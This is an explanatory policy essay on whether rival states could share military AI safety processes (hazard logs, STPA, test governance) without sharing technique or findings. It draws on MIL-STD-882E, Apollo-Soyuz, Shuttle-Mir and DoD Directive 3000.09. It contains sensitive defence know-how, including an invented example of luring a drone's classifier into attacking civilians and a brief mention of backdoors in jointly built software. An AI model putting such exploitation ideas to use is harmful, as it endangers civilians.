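# Sharing military AI safety processes with a rival state

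## The case for sharing process without technique

Military AI is software, much of it built with machine learning, that armed forces use to sort intelligence, identify targets, advise commanders and steer uncrewed vehicles. The United States and China lead its development and are building it into their military platforms. Safety work on these systems aims to prevent accidents, meaning unintended death, injury, damage or engagement. Most of this work is domestic, with each military testing and reviewing its own equipment. There is a smaller debate about whether a state should help a rival do the same, and how much it would have to reveal.

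A state has reason to want fewer accidents in a rival's forces. An uncrewed aircraft that fires by mistake can kill a neighbour's soldiers or civilians, and the neighbour then has to decide whether the shot was deliberate. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides such a crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. A crisis can begin with a technical failure, either an error in the model (which engineers may or may not be able to identify) or a signal distorted by natural conditions. It can also begin with a government's provocative use of the system. The harmed state may then retaliate, perhaps with AI-enabled platforms that can also fail. *AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes two problems that make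 matters worse. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a commander intended what an autonomous system did, and nobody can recall a system that has lost its communication link. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that fear of falling behind may lead each side to cut testing short, which raises the risk of accidents.

Sharing safety methods can strengthen a rival, because a weapon that fails less often is usually a better weapon. Imbrie and Kania, in a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that collaboration on AI safety can reduce accidents and miscalculation among great powers but may also let competitors field AI-enabled systems faster and more effectively. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives examples from AI research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's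 outputs and training favours the outputs they rate highly, can instil whatever values the trainer prefers. A test that measures how well a model assists a cyberattack can help someone train the model to do it. Research into the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These examples are all technical methods, which suggests that a state could share its organisational arrangements with a rival and withhold the methods.

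### Process, technique and findings

The narrower offer depends on dividing safety work into three parts. Process covers who must do what and when, under what authority, and what they must record, but not how they do the technical work. Technique is the methods and tools used for that work, such as a simulator or a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar inputs. Findings are what the process and technique revealed about a particular system, such as a failure mode or an error rate.

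A landlord's yearly boiler inspection involves process, technique and findings. The process is a checklist that requires a licensed engineer to inspect the boiler every twelve months, sign and date the record, and shut the boiler down if a serious fault remains unresolved. The technique is knowing how to sample the flue gas and which reading means that the burner is failing. The cracked flue that last year's inspection turned up at one address is a finding. A competitor who obtained the checklist would learn nothing about that address and very little about gas engineering.

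However, the boundary between process and technique depends on how the checklist is worded. An instruction to run the boiler at full load and reject it above a stated reading includes technique. Even a plain checklist can pass on findings in a general form, because checklists are based on past failures. An instruction to check the flue is probably there because flues have cracked.

For a target-recognition system, process would include a rule that an officer outside the programme must approve the test report before the system is fielded, while technique would include a method for generating test images of camouflaged vehicles. The discovery that the system mistakes ambulances for troop carriers in snow is a finding, which a state would guard closely because an enemy could use it to fool the system.

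With these terms, the argument for sharing has four premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A state can pass on process while keeping technique and findings to itself. The evidence here is mostly documentary. One takes a real standard or test policy, strikes out everything that tells an engineer how to do the work, and looks at what remains. Past exchanges that leaked also count, such as the American reviews of Chinese Long March rocket failures in the 1990s.
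2. Process alone lowers accident risk. This calls for accident records from industries in which a regulator imposed duties on organisations and left the methods to them. Such evidence is hard to read, since process and technique tend to arrive together.
3. The rival will use what it receives. The rival's own rules and institutions bear on this, along with its conduct after earlier exchanges. The characteristic failure is decoupling, in which an organisation adopts a process on paper while daily practice stays as it was.
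4. Fewer accidents on the rival's side are worth more to the sharing state than any capability it gives away. No dataset settles this. It rests on judgements about how accidents escalate and how much military value dependability adds.

The argument needs all four, but they are in tension. A process general enough to leak nothing may be too general to prevent accidents. If a process does prevent accidents, that will tend to make the rival's systems more useful in war.

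### Why protocols look safer than evaluations

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) contains the fullest published defence of the claim that states can share processes without sharing techniques. The paper identifies four risks that a state runs when it works with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones. It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead. It could expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, as when a study of AI-assisted cyberattacks requires detailed knowledge of a country's own networks. And it could let a hostile partner do harm, for example by planting a backdoor in jointly built software.

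They then assess several areas of cooperation for these risks. They define "protocols" as codified procedures for getting good outcomes from AI research and development, which is close to process as defined above. "Evaluations" are methods for measuring what a system can do and how safe it is. "Infrastructure" covers shared software, computing power and similar resources.

| Risk | Protocols | Evaluations | Infrastructure |
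|---|---|---|---|
| Advances AI capabilities generally | Low for established topics, where the work is standardisation | Low directly, though a hard test can become a target for developers | Present, since general-purpose tools also speed capability research; the added effect may be small |
| Advances the rival in particular | Minimal where both sides already share the knowledge | Higher for methods that draw out a system's best performance | Present, though partners can more easily notice each other's progress on a shared system |
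| Exposes sensitive information | Not necessarily; depends on subject and level of detail | High for cyber-offence, low for false or biased content | Present if the work builds on national infrastructure |
| Gives an opening for harm | No direct harm, since nobody touches a system; states may bend standards to their own interests | Low for shared datasets, higher for joint testing with privileged access | Backdoors and misuse of computing power |

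On this basis, Bucknall and colleagues judge protocols a less challenging area for cooperation than evaluations or infrastructure, though they do not advise against work on either. They give a similarly favourable rating to mechanisms for verifying claims about AI systems, but those are technical devices and would count as technique here. The ratings are reasoned judgements and do not rest on a study of what earlier exchanges revealed.

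The main argument for sharing protocols is that writing one codifies knowledge the parties already share, so a rival gains little, and that the work brings nobody into contact with an actual AI system. RAND had expressed a similar preference a few months earlier, calling it the "safer bet" to avoid technical matters and concentrate on topics such as risk management protocols or incident reporting.

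Bucknall and colleagues, writing about AI safety in general, caution that whether a protocol exposes sensitive information may depend on its subject and how specific it is. Their example of a risky case is detailed best practice regarding national security, and they recommend avoiding such areas and cooperating on less sensitive ones. That would exclude nearly everything in a proposal to share military safety processes. Their favourable rating therefore applies, at most, to a military test policy with the detail removed, and somebody has to show that such a version is still worth having. They also see scope for more detailed protocols than states have so far agreed, which is a reasonable ambition for civilian AI but harder to achieve for military AI.

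Advocates of sharing consider protocols harmless mainly because they codify what both sides already know, but this also means the rival's engineers would learn nothing new from them. Sharing could still help, because an agreed text can make someone responsible for a practice both sides already know is sound, for example by giving an outside reviewer the power to stop a deployment. CNAS makes a related point that public statements of principle give officials a document to cite when they argue for caution within a bureaucracy. A process that is new to the rival would add more, but advocates could no longer use shared knowledge as the reason it is harmless. They would have to show from its text that no technique or findings remain in it.

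### Confidence-building measures and earlier proposals

The idea of telling a rival something about one's own safety arrangements predates Bucknall and colleagues' paper and grew out of Cold War diplomacy. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step between rivals that reduces uncertainty and the risk of unintended conflict. These measures generally fall into four groups: sharing information, admitting inspectors or observers, setting rules of the road for military operations, and limiting readiness or operations. Unlike arms control, they do not require anyone to give up weapons. As CNAS recounts, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline between their leaders in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their navies and set up regular consultation. The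 1975 Helsinki conference formalised the concept.

The record since then is mixed. China and India fought along their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several such measures, but both sides generally kept to agreements against using firearms, which probably reduced the death toll. American and Chinese ships and aircraft have continued to have incidents despite agreements meant to prevent them.

Imbrie and Kania brought this approach to AI safety at the end of the 2010s. A short version of their proposals, which CSET also carries, begins with common definitions and track 2 dialogue (talks between academics and former officials who have no government authority). Shared methods for testing and verifying AI systems would come next, and military-to-military discussion later still. If the early steps worked, they wanted to go beyond process and have experts from the United States, China and Russia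 explore failsafe mechanisms and supervisory algorithms together. Their model was the Cold War offer to share permissive action links (devices that block unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon), a precedent that did pass on technique.

One measure that Horowitz and Scharre discuss, without advocating it, is narrower. States would publish details of how they test military systems and evaluate the results, but would not reveal specific technical capabilities. They compare this with American practice on legal reviews of new weapons. The United States urges other states to hold stringent reviews but does not release its own reviews of particular weapons.

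More recent proposals roughly follow this line. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, replied to Sisson with a list of steps for Washington and Beijing that includes exchanging testing principles and "documenting processes (not code)" for AI in surveillance, command and weapons platforms. Kahl also suggests a joint taxonomy of failure modes and incidents. Two members of the Chinese delegation to the same track 2 dialogue made compatible suggestions. Xiao Qian favours exchange in low-sensitivity areas such as safety principles and best practices, and Sun Chenghao proposes a detailed log that sorts AI errors by their nature and impact. Because the log's column headings describe process and its entries record findings, the two countries could agree on the headings without sharing any entries.

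Scharre still urges Washington to share best practices for making sure that military AI performs as designed, in *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards*, written with Jacob Stokes and Josh Wallin for Breaking Defense. They propose sharing these practices with militaries around the world, and for China in particular they put human control of nuclear decisions first. Governments have so far agreed on channels and principles. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported a planned channel for AI-related incidents in September, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described a November understanding that neither side has explained how to carry out.

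None of these proposals removes the risk that successful sharing will make a rival's military AI more effective. Horowitz and Scharre concede that if transparency about testing works, adversaries may field more effective systems. They think a state can reduce this risk by sharing only high-level information about its bureaucratic processes. That protects against leaks of technique but does much less to stop the process itself from making a rival's systems more dependable. They conclude that a country would have to weigh whether a rival's better AI or its unsafe AI is the greater danger. RAND makes a similar concession about non-technical cooperation, comparing it to seatbelts and brakes, which may lead people to drive faster. American officials declined to share nuclear launch controls with Pakistan partly because they feared that Pakistan would then keep its weapons at higher readiness.

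The number of accidents a rival has in a year is roughly the number of missions its systems fly multiplied by the chance of an accident on each. If a shared process cuts that chance by a quarter, total accidents fall only when the rival responds by increasing its missions by less than a third. With a larger increase, the sharing state faces more accidents and a more capable opponent. Even with a smaller one, sharing is worthwhile only if the benefit of fewer accidents outweighs the military value the rival gains from more dependable systems.

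The rival would probably have gained part of that value anyway. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers are likely to discover most of the same technical secrets sooner or later, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. That argument is strongest for techniques at the research frontier. It is weaker for the rule that someone outside a programme must sign the test report, which a rival can find in many public manuals. The case for sharing probably also varies with the system. It looks strongest for drones that patrol close to foreign forces in peacetime, because the sharing state's own sailors and pilots are among the likeliest victims of a malfunction. It looks weakest for weapons that the rival would take out of storage only in a war.

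## Hazard analysis and the hazard log

One of those public manuals is MIL-STD-882E, the US military's standard for system safety, which is the work of finding and controlling hazards in equipment from first design to disposal. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an accident, or "mishap" in American military documents. The Pentagon issued the first version in July 1969, according to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008). The current revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is free to download from EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E* page. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* lists an amendment from September 2023. China's military has standards modelled on American ones. A working group has been considering a revision F, but the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a safety supplement for one of its test complexes, still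 cited revision E in May 2026.

The 2012 text sets out eight steps. A programme first writes down how it will manage hazards and who will accept the risks that remain. Its engineers then look for hazards, rate each one, list possible remedies, choose and apply some of them, and check that they work. An official signs to accept the remaining risk, and the programme monitors the hazards until the military disposes of the equipment. The programme records each step in a hazard log that both the contractor and the government can read.

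Engineers rate a hazard by how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is. An accident is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. Critical covers a permanent partial disability, injuries that could put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. Marginal means an injury that causes someone to miss at least one working day or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million, and Negligible means anything less. Engineers then use a matrix to combine the two ratings into a risk level.

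| Probability, across a fleet | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Frequent: happens continuously | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| B. Probable: happens frequently | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| C. Occasional: happens several times | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| D. Remote: unlikely, but reasonable to expect | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
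| E. Improbable: unlikely, but possible | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| F. Eliminated: the hazard no longer exists | None | None | None | None |

"Improbable" generally means less than one chance in a million. Training and warnings, however extensive, cannot change a hazard's rating to "Eliminated", so a hazard that could kill someone is rated at least "Medium" for as long as it exists.

The severity scale covers deaths, injuries, environmental damage and financial loss, which leaves a gap for a state that wants fewer crises with its rival. If a drone strays over a border, points its targeting radar at a frigate and flies home without hurting anyone or damaging anything, the episode would probably not count as an accident, although it could start a crisis of the sort Sisson describes. The standard lets a service approve its own version of the scale, so two states could agree to add a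 category for incidents with foreign forces without disclosing anything about their equipment.

The remedies come in an order of precedence, with the most effective at the top. Consider an invented patrol drone with a target classifier, a program that has learned from labelled images to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. When the classifier labels a vehicle military, the drone attacks after twenty seconds unless an operator cancels. Sometimes the label is wrong. The programme could respond in five ways:

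1. Eliminate the hazard through the choice of design, for instance by flying the drone unarmed.
2. Alter the design to make the accident rarer or less severe, for instance by limiting attacks to vehicle types that have no civilian lookalike.
3. Add an engineered feature that interrupts the accident, such as a lock that blocks the weapon until a second sensor agrees.
4. Add a warning that alerts the operator when the classifier is unsure.
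5. Rely on signs, procedures, training or protective equipment, for instance by teaching operators to look twice.

For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth option alone.

Someone must then confirm by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the remedy works. Before the programme exposes people to the remaining risk, an official must accept it in a signed document. A separate Pentagon instruction determines which officials may do so and requires more senior ones for greater risks. For Serious and High risks, a user representative of equal rank must also agree. Nobody in this arrangement represents foreign sailors or civilians. If accident reports or experience in service later show that a risk is higher than the official believed, an official must accept it again at the new level.

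### Software and the testing it requires

Software does not fit the probability scale well because each program is usually written for one application, so engineers have no record of past failures from which to estimate a rate. The problem is worse when a system has learned its behaviour from data. The standard therefore combines severity with how much control the software has to produce a criticality index from 1 (the most demanding) to 5.

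| Software control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware but leaves time to intervene, or displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
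| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The hypothetical drone belongs in the second category because the operator has time to cancel. Its mistakes could kill people, so its index is 1. At that index, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip analysing the code, and at index 3 the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no safety analysis or testing. A programme that leaves out work required at index 1 must record a High risk. Its manager must then decide whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of that risk.

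These rules mostly describe process. They specify which parts of the software engineers must examine, but leave the methods to a separate handbook and NATO guidance. If a contract does not prescribe a hazard analysis technique, the contractor proposes one and the programme manager approves it. A state could therefore share most of the standard without explaining how to do the analysis. This lack of detail may also limit the standard's value. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard provides little detail on specific ways to reduce risk, and proposes filling the gap with a car industry standard.

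### Looking for unsafe commands

Analysts using traditional methods often list a system's parts and ask how each could fail. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which every part may have worked. According to the *STPA Primer*, the approaches differ because STPA is based on systems theory, while older methods draw on reliability theory. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists flawed assumptions, missing requirements, human confusion and interactions between systems among the causes STPA can anticipate.

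An analyst begins by defining the losses to prevent. The next step is to draw the control structure, showing which people and machines give commands to which others and what feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions and works out how each could come about. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* gives four types of unsafe control action, and all four could occur with the drone:

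- A controller omits a command that safety requires, as when the operator fails to cancel an attack on a civilian vehicle.
- It gives an unsafe command, as when the drone's computer orders that attack.
- It gives a command too early or too late, as when the operator cancels after twenty-one seconds.
- It stops a command too soon or continues it too long, as when a slow radio link makes the computer close the cancellation period after twelve seconds.

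Many of these errors begin with a mistaken process model, which is STPA's term for an operator's or computer's picture of the situation. Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose computer disables its thruster in mid-air because it wrongly registers that the craft has landed. The software worked as its designers intended. In the drone example, the operator's screen might show "military" in the same way whether one sensor or two support that label. An operator who assumes that two sensors agree will let the attack go ahead. A list of failed components would not include this hazard, because the classifier is as accurate as its specification requires and the radio link is sound.

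STPA counts as technique, but the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives detailed instructions that anyone may use for non-commercial purposes, so withholding it from a rival would protect nothing. The results of applying STPA to a real drone, however, would be as sensitive as any other findings.

The method also works on organisations. An analyst can treat a programme manager as a controller and flight approval as a control action, then look for ways the manager could approve a flight too early or based on a false report. Two rivals could analyse a proposed approval procedure together in this way without discussing any weapon.

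### A log entry with technique and findings removed

The standard's fullest specification for a hazard log has eighteen fields, not counting those for hazardous materials. The table fills in these eighteen fields for the invented drone and classifies each entry as process, technique or findings.

| Field | Invented entry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Classifier labels a civilian pickup truck as a military vehicle | Findings |
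| System | K-7 patrol drone | Findings |
| Subsystem | Target classifier and infrared camera | Findings |
| Applicability | Software release 4.2 | Findings |
| Requirements reference | Specification 4.7: attack only at a classifier confidence of 95% or more | Technique |
| System mode | Armed patrol; operator has twenty seconds to cancel | Findings |
| Causal factor | Too few training images of pickups with covered loads at dusk | Findings |
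| Effects | Drone prepares to attack; operator sees the label "military" | Findings |
| Accident | Death of civilians | Findings |
| Initial risk | 1C, High | Findings |
| Target risk | 1E, Medium | Findings |
| Risk for a particular event | 1E, Medium, for a test on a closed range | Findings |
| Mitigation | Retrain on dusk images; block the weapon unless radar shows a military outline | Technique |
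| Status | Open; remedy installed, verification incomplete | Process |
| Verification method | Replay 5,000 dusk images, then fly sixty passes over test vehicles | Technique |
| Responsible people | Contractor's lead engineer applies the remedy; government safety manager checks it | Process |
| Risk acceptance | Programme manager signed for the range test on 14 May; nobody has signed for fielding | Process |
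| Change record | Safety engineer opened the entry on 3 March; every later change carries a name and date | Process |

The drone's name and software release belong with the findings, even though they are not discoveries, because they tie everything else to a real weapon. Removing the findings and technique leaves all the field names and four of the eighteen entries. From these, a reader learns that one person applies the remedy and another checks it, that a manager has accepted the risk of a test but nobody has accepted the risk of fielding, and that the programme keeps a history of changes.

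That is enough for a rival's programme office to set up a log. It could copy the fields, give each hazard an owner, forbid flights while a signature is missing, and send an inspector to find entries that nobody has updated for six months. It could not tell which drone the entry concerned or what caused the classifier's error. An enemy who had the deleted lines could park covered pickups along a road at dusk and draw the drone into killing civilians.

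The stripped entry would help a rival most with hazards its engineers already know about. Suppose a junior engineer has noticed that the rival's own drone misidentifies pickup trucks, but nobody is responsible for dealing with the problem and the trial goes ahead. If the log requires an owner and a signature, an officer must either delay the trial or accept the risk by name. If no engineer has noticed the fault, the blank log won't reveal it. A log can also become mere paperwork, as it did for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft before one caught fire and crashed in 2006.

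Process and findings cannot be cleanly separated in hazard identification, because the process relies on earlier findings. To compile its first list of hazards, a contractor reviews accident reports, test documents, lessons learned and hazard logs from similar and older systems. A state could share the instruction to review such records without sharing the records themselves, but a rival with few of its own would have little to review.

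Checklists of generalised findings supply some of what is missing. The standard's list for early analysis includes inadvertent activation, incompatible materials and software commands that come at the wrong time or with the wrong magnitude. These items are too broad to reveal anything about a particular weapon. It would be harder to decide how specific to make a checklist for target classifiers. "Test with covered pickups at dusk" would expose the drone's weakness, and "Test with covered loads and in poor light" would hint at it. "Test in all operating conditions" would be safe to share, but most engineers would have thought of it already.

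The mitigation field raises a similar difficulty, because a useful description of a remedy names the method. A sharing state could replace the description with its place in the order of precedence, so that the drone's radar lock became "engineered feature". It could also reduce the causal factor to "software", one of the broad categories that the standard suggests. The rival would then see that the programme changed the machine as well as warning the operator, but not how the machine was changed. The state could also teach with invented entries like the one above, which can be complete without describing any real system. However, an author with access to real logs may accidentally reproduce a real failure in an invented entry.

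### What each side disclosed for Apollo-Soyuz

The closest precedent for exchanging hazard assessments with a rival comes from spaceflight. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock an Apollo spacecraft with a Soyuz, and they did so in July 1975. The crews were to board each other's spacecraft, so each government needed to know what could kill its people there.

Each country wrote safety reports on its own hardware for the other, according to the independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report to the NASA Administrator* (1975). NASA's later history of its work with Soyuz (2010) adds that engineers and managers from both countries approved the reports. The Soyuz reports covered the docking latches, propulsion and control, fire, explosive devices, cabin pressure, radio commands, and manufacturing and testing.

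Reports like these consist largely of technique and findings. The fire report described how Soviet designers kept electronic equipment outside the crew compartment in nitrogen, limited cabin oxygen to 31%, and tested components in 40% oxygen. The cabin pressure report concluded that the system could cope with a leak through a hole five millimetres wide.

One hazard was that stray radio energy might set off the small explosive charges Soyuz used to separate its modules and release its parachutes. NASA calculated that the safe current for the Soviet devices was 50 milliamps, compared with one ampere for Apollo's, so it limited the directions in which Apollo's main antenna could point. Soviet engineers then exposed a full-scale Soyuz mockup to radio power, and their results suggested that the charges were safe and the antenna restriction might be unnecessary. Neither side could have settled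 this by reading the other's safety procedures.

Those procedures differed considerably. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel observed that the Soviet programme did not appear to have a formal safety organisation like NASA's. It made designers responsible for safety and relied on flight tests to prove the result. NASA did not insist on a change. Apollo-Soyuz is evidence that rivals can exchange findings about a shared mission while each keeps its own process, which is almost the opposite of what advocates of process-only sharing propose.

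NASA staff had to show that they needed a piece of information for the joint mission, and Soviet engineers needed their managers' permission to release it. The exchange worked best when NASA described an Apollo system before asking about its Soyuz equivalent. Sometimes Soviet engineers refused an American document because accepting it would have obliged them to give the same detail in return. Both countries left their launch rockets out of the exchange.

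NASA's safety office filled some of the gaps with reports of its own. Its study of the Soyuz electrical system drew on lectures that a Soviet official had prepared to train control-centre staff. But the panel's report of February 1975, five months before the flight, listed information on the safety margins of Soyuz tanks as still missing. Apart from the docking system, Americans had examined almost no Soviet flight hardware.

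The exchange also revealed design ideas. NASA engineers had expected Soyuz to be inferior but found that some of its critical control systems had three redundant channels where Apollo had two. They also learned that the Soviet docking system absorbed shocks with an electromechanical damper, while Apollo's hydraulic one needed heaters. Neither detail gave the United States a military advantage, but engineers who receive a hazard assessment detailed enough to reassure them will often learn something about the other country's designs.

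### How the Soviets explained their failures

Soviet accidents tested how far the Americans would trust these assurances. In August 1974, Soyuz 15 failed to dock with the Salyut 3 space station and came home after two days. *The Partnership*, NASA's official history of the project (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), recounts that Senator William Proxmire demanded a full safety review. Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet technical director, told his American counterpart, Glynn Lunney, that the flight had tested an automatic docking system which the joint mission would not use. According to the minutes of their next meeting, some readings had also gone outside the permitted range during the approach, so the crew had switched the system off as instructed. The same account describes the night landing as planned.

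This explanation addressed NASA's main concern, whether the fault could recur on the joint flight, but the Americans had little means of checking it. The Soviets also reported setting up investigation boards after Soyuz 15 and after Soyuz 11, whose three cosmonauts died in 1971. When a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975 and the crew made an emergency return, the Soviets gave NASA some information about the failure, even though the agreement did not cover rockets.

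Soyuz 16, a full rehearsal in December 1974, gave NASA more information. Moscow offered five days' notice of the launch if NASA would keep it from the press. NASA declined because secrecy conflicted with its practice of informing the public, and asked to be told only when it could also announce the launch. Its stations then tracked the spacecraft, and Bushuyev's team later supplied detailed results on life support and docking. A democracy that wants a rival's accident reports may face the same problem if the rival offers them only in confidence.

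The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had no first-hand data on Soyuz and relied on the judgement of Americans who had worked with the Soviet engineers. When its members wanted to question Bushuyev, Lunney worried that pointed questions from strangers would seem like an inquisition and offered to raise the subjects for them. Ezell and Ezell note that the Russian word *bezopasnost'* means both safety and security, so Lunney's interpreter also had to explain that the panel was not an intelligence body. The Chinese word *anquan* has the same two meanings, so a proposal to discuss AI safety with Beijing may need a similar explanation.

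### A deeper exchange on Shuttle-Mir

Twenty years later the two countries did discuss process. Between 1995 and 1998, American space shuttles docked with the Russian station Mir, and astronauts lived on board. Under a joint safety policy of 1993, each country accepted the other's safety programme. The policy committed both sides to understanding each other's processes and resolving differences, and allowed detailed assessments of specific issues.

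Russian specialists told NASA that they had no separate safety requirement and handled safety mainly as a part of reliability. They also described who approved a spacecraft for flight. A representative of the Ministry of Defence and the chief designer both signed for hardware, and the designer could overrule the ministry but almost never did. A separate institute independently assessed every flight. This information is similar to the four process entries in the drone's log, and NASA could learn it without receiving any component drawings.

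NASA used this knowledge to judge Russian assurances and did not ask Russia to adopt American procedures. It had explained why in 1993, while considering Soyuz as a lifeboat for a planned space station. Applying its full safety programme to a proven spacecraft would have been very expensive and, NASA believed, would have invalidated the flight record that made Soyuz trustworthy. In 1995, when Norman Thagard became the first American to launch on a Soyuz, the Russians certified the flight under their own process. The joint hazard reports covered the shuttle's docking with Mir but not the Soyuz.

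Russia's account of a later failure was much fuller than the Soviet account of Soyuz 15. In August 1997 a returning Soyuz fired its landing rockets too early and hit the ground harder than normal. Investigators concluded that moisture in connectors had caused a short circuit, which bypassed the sensor that measures height above the ground. The Russian co-chair of the joint safety group described the fault and the correction to NASA, and explained the design of the landing system and its safeguards against early firing.

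Shuttle-Mir is better evidence about exchange between partners than between rivals, because the relationship had changed by then. Russia had joined the International Space Station, and NASA had signed a contract for $400 million of Russian goods and services. Even before that, NASA had obtained information more easily than in the 1970s because the manufacturer of Soyuz hoped to sell the spacecraft as a lifeboat. Personal trust also helped, and working groups whose leaders stayed in place did better than those with high turnover.

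Rival states' military drones operate near each other's forces, but they have no docking port to define what each side needs to know. Two countries that patrol the same strait could limit an exchange to hazards from these encounters. Each might disclose whether its drone circles, climbs or returns to base when it loses its radio link. That would go beyond sharing process, because it is a finding about a real system, but it would reveal little about the software. The other side could check part of the disclosure by watching the drone, much as NASA tracked Soyuz 16.

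## Test governance

Test governance is the set of rules for moving a system from approval for testing to approval for fielding. In the drone's hazard log, for example, a manager had signed off on a test on a closed range, but nobody had signed off on fielding. The rules set out who writes the requirements, who tests, what the system must pass before fielding, which changes require a retest, who can stop the system or waive a test, and who signs off. A defence ministry can publish all of these rules without explaining how to run any of the tests.

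### The American senior review

The United States has published its rules for autonomous weapons in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09 and first issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. This senior review is in addition to the standard weapons review (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

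| Decision | Answer in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|
| Who sets requirements | The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for testing during development; the director of operational test and evaluation oversees standards for testing in realistic conditions |
| Who tests | The service that is developing the weapon, with the same two officials evaluating the work |
| What the weapon must pass before fielding | Seven checks, which cover human judgement, safety, test results, training, the operator's controls, the Pentagon's AI principles and the law |
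| What triggers a retest | Any change after initial operational testing; a substantial change in algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures also requires a new senior review |
| Who can stop or waive | Any of the three reviewers can withhold approval; the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need |
| Who signs | Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research |

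The invented patrol drone would need this review. Its operator can cancel an attack, but the drone needs no further input to carry one out, so it would count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. If the operator had to choose each target, the drone would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or other drones are also exempt, provided they fire at equipment and not at people. Under MIL-STD-882E, however, the original drone's software counts as semi-autonomous, so a rival that adopted both documents would have to notice that they define "semi-autonomous" differently.

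DoD Directive 3000.09 describes almost no testing techniques. It requires testers to use the "best-available" methods but names few of them. It also makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but gives no figures. A state could give such a document to a rival without exposing a weapon, and the Pentagon in effect did so when it released the 2023 revision. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presented the revision as evidence of American transparency.

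Sharing the process could make the rival's weapons more effective. Testers must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The definition of failure includes jamming and decoys as well as coding errors, and reviewers must confirm that engineers can reprogram the system quickly. A drone that passes these checks is less likely to attack a civilian truck, but it is also harder for an enemy to fool. The state sharing the process could remove the clauses about enemy action, but that would weaken the safety process because jamming can also cause accidents.

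There is little public evidence on whether the senior review prevents accidents. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had earlier said no system had yet needed the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or those that did had received waivers. Later official statements were more ambiguous. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waiver.

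The rules are also due to change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

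### What Britain publishes and withholds

Britain's review of military AI starts from the risk of the application, while the American review starts from the weapon's autonomy. The British rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers military AI generally. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, defence organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and an ethical risk assessment determines how senior the approving official must be. UK Defence Journal, covering the ministry's 2025 progress report, reported that every major organisation in the ministry had appointed one of these officers. The ministry has since issued a handbook, which Burges Salmon describes as guidance for suppliers on how to design and assure AI at each stage of a system's life.

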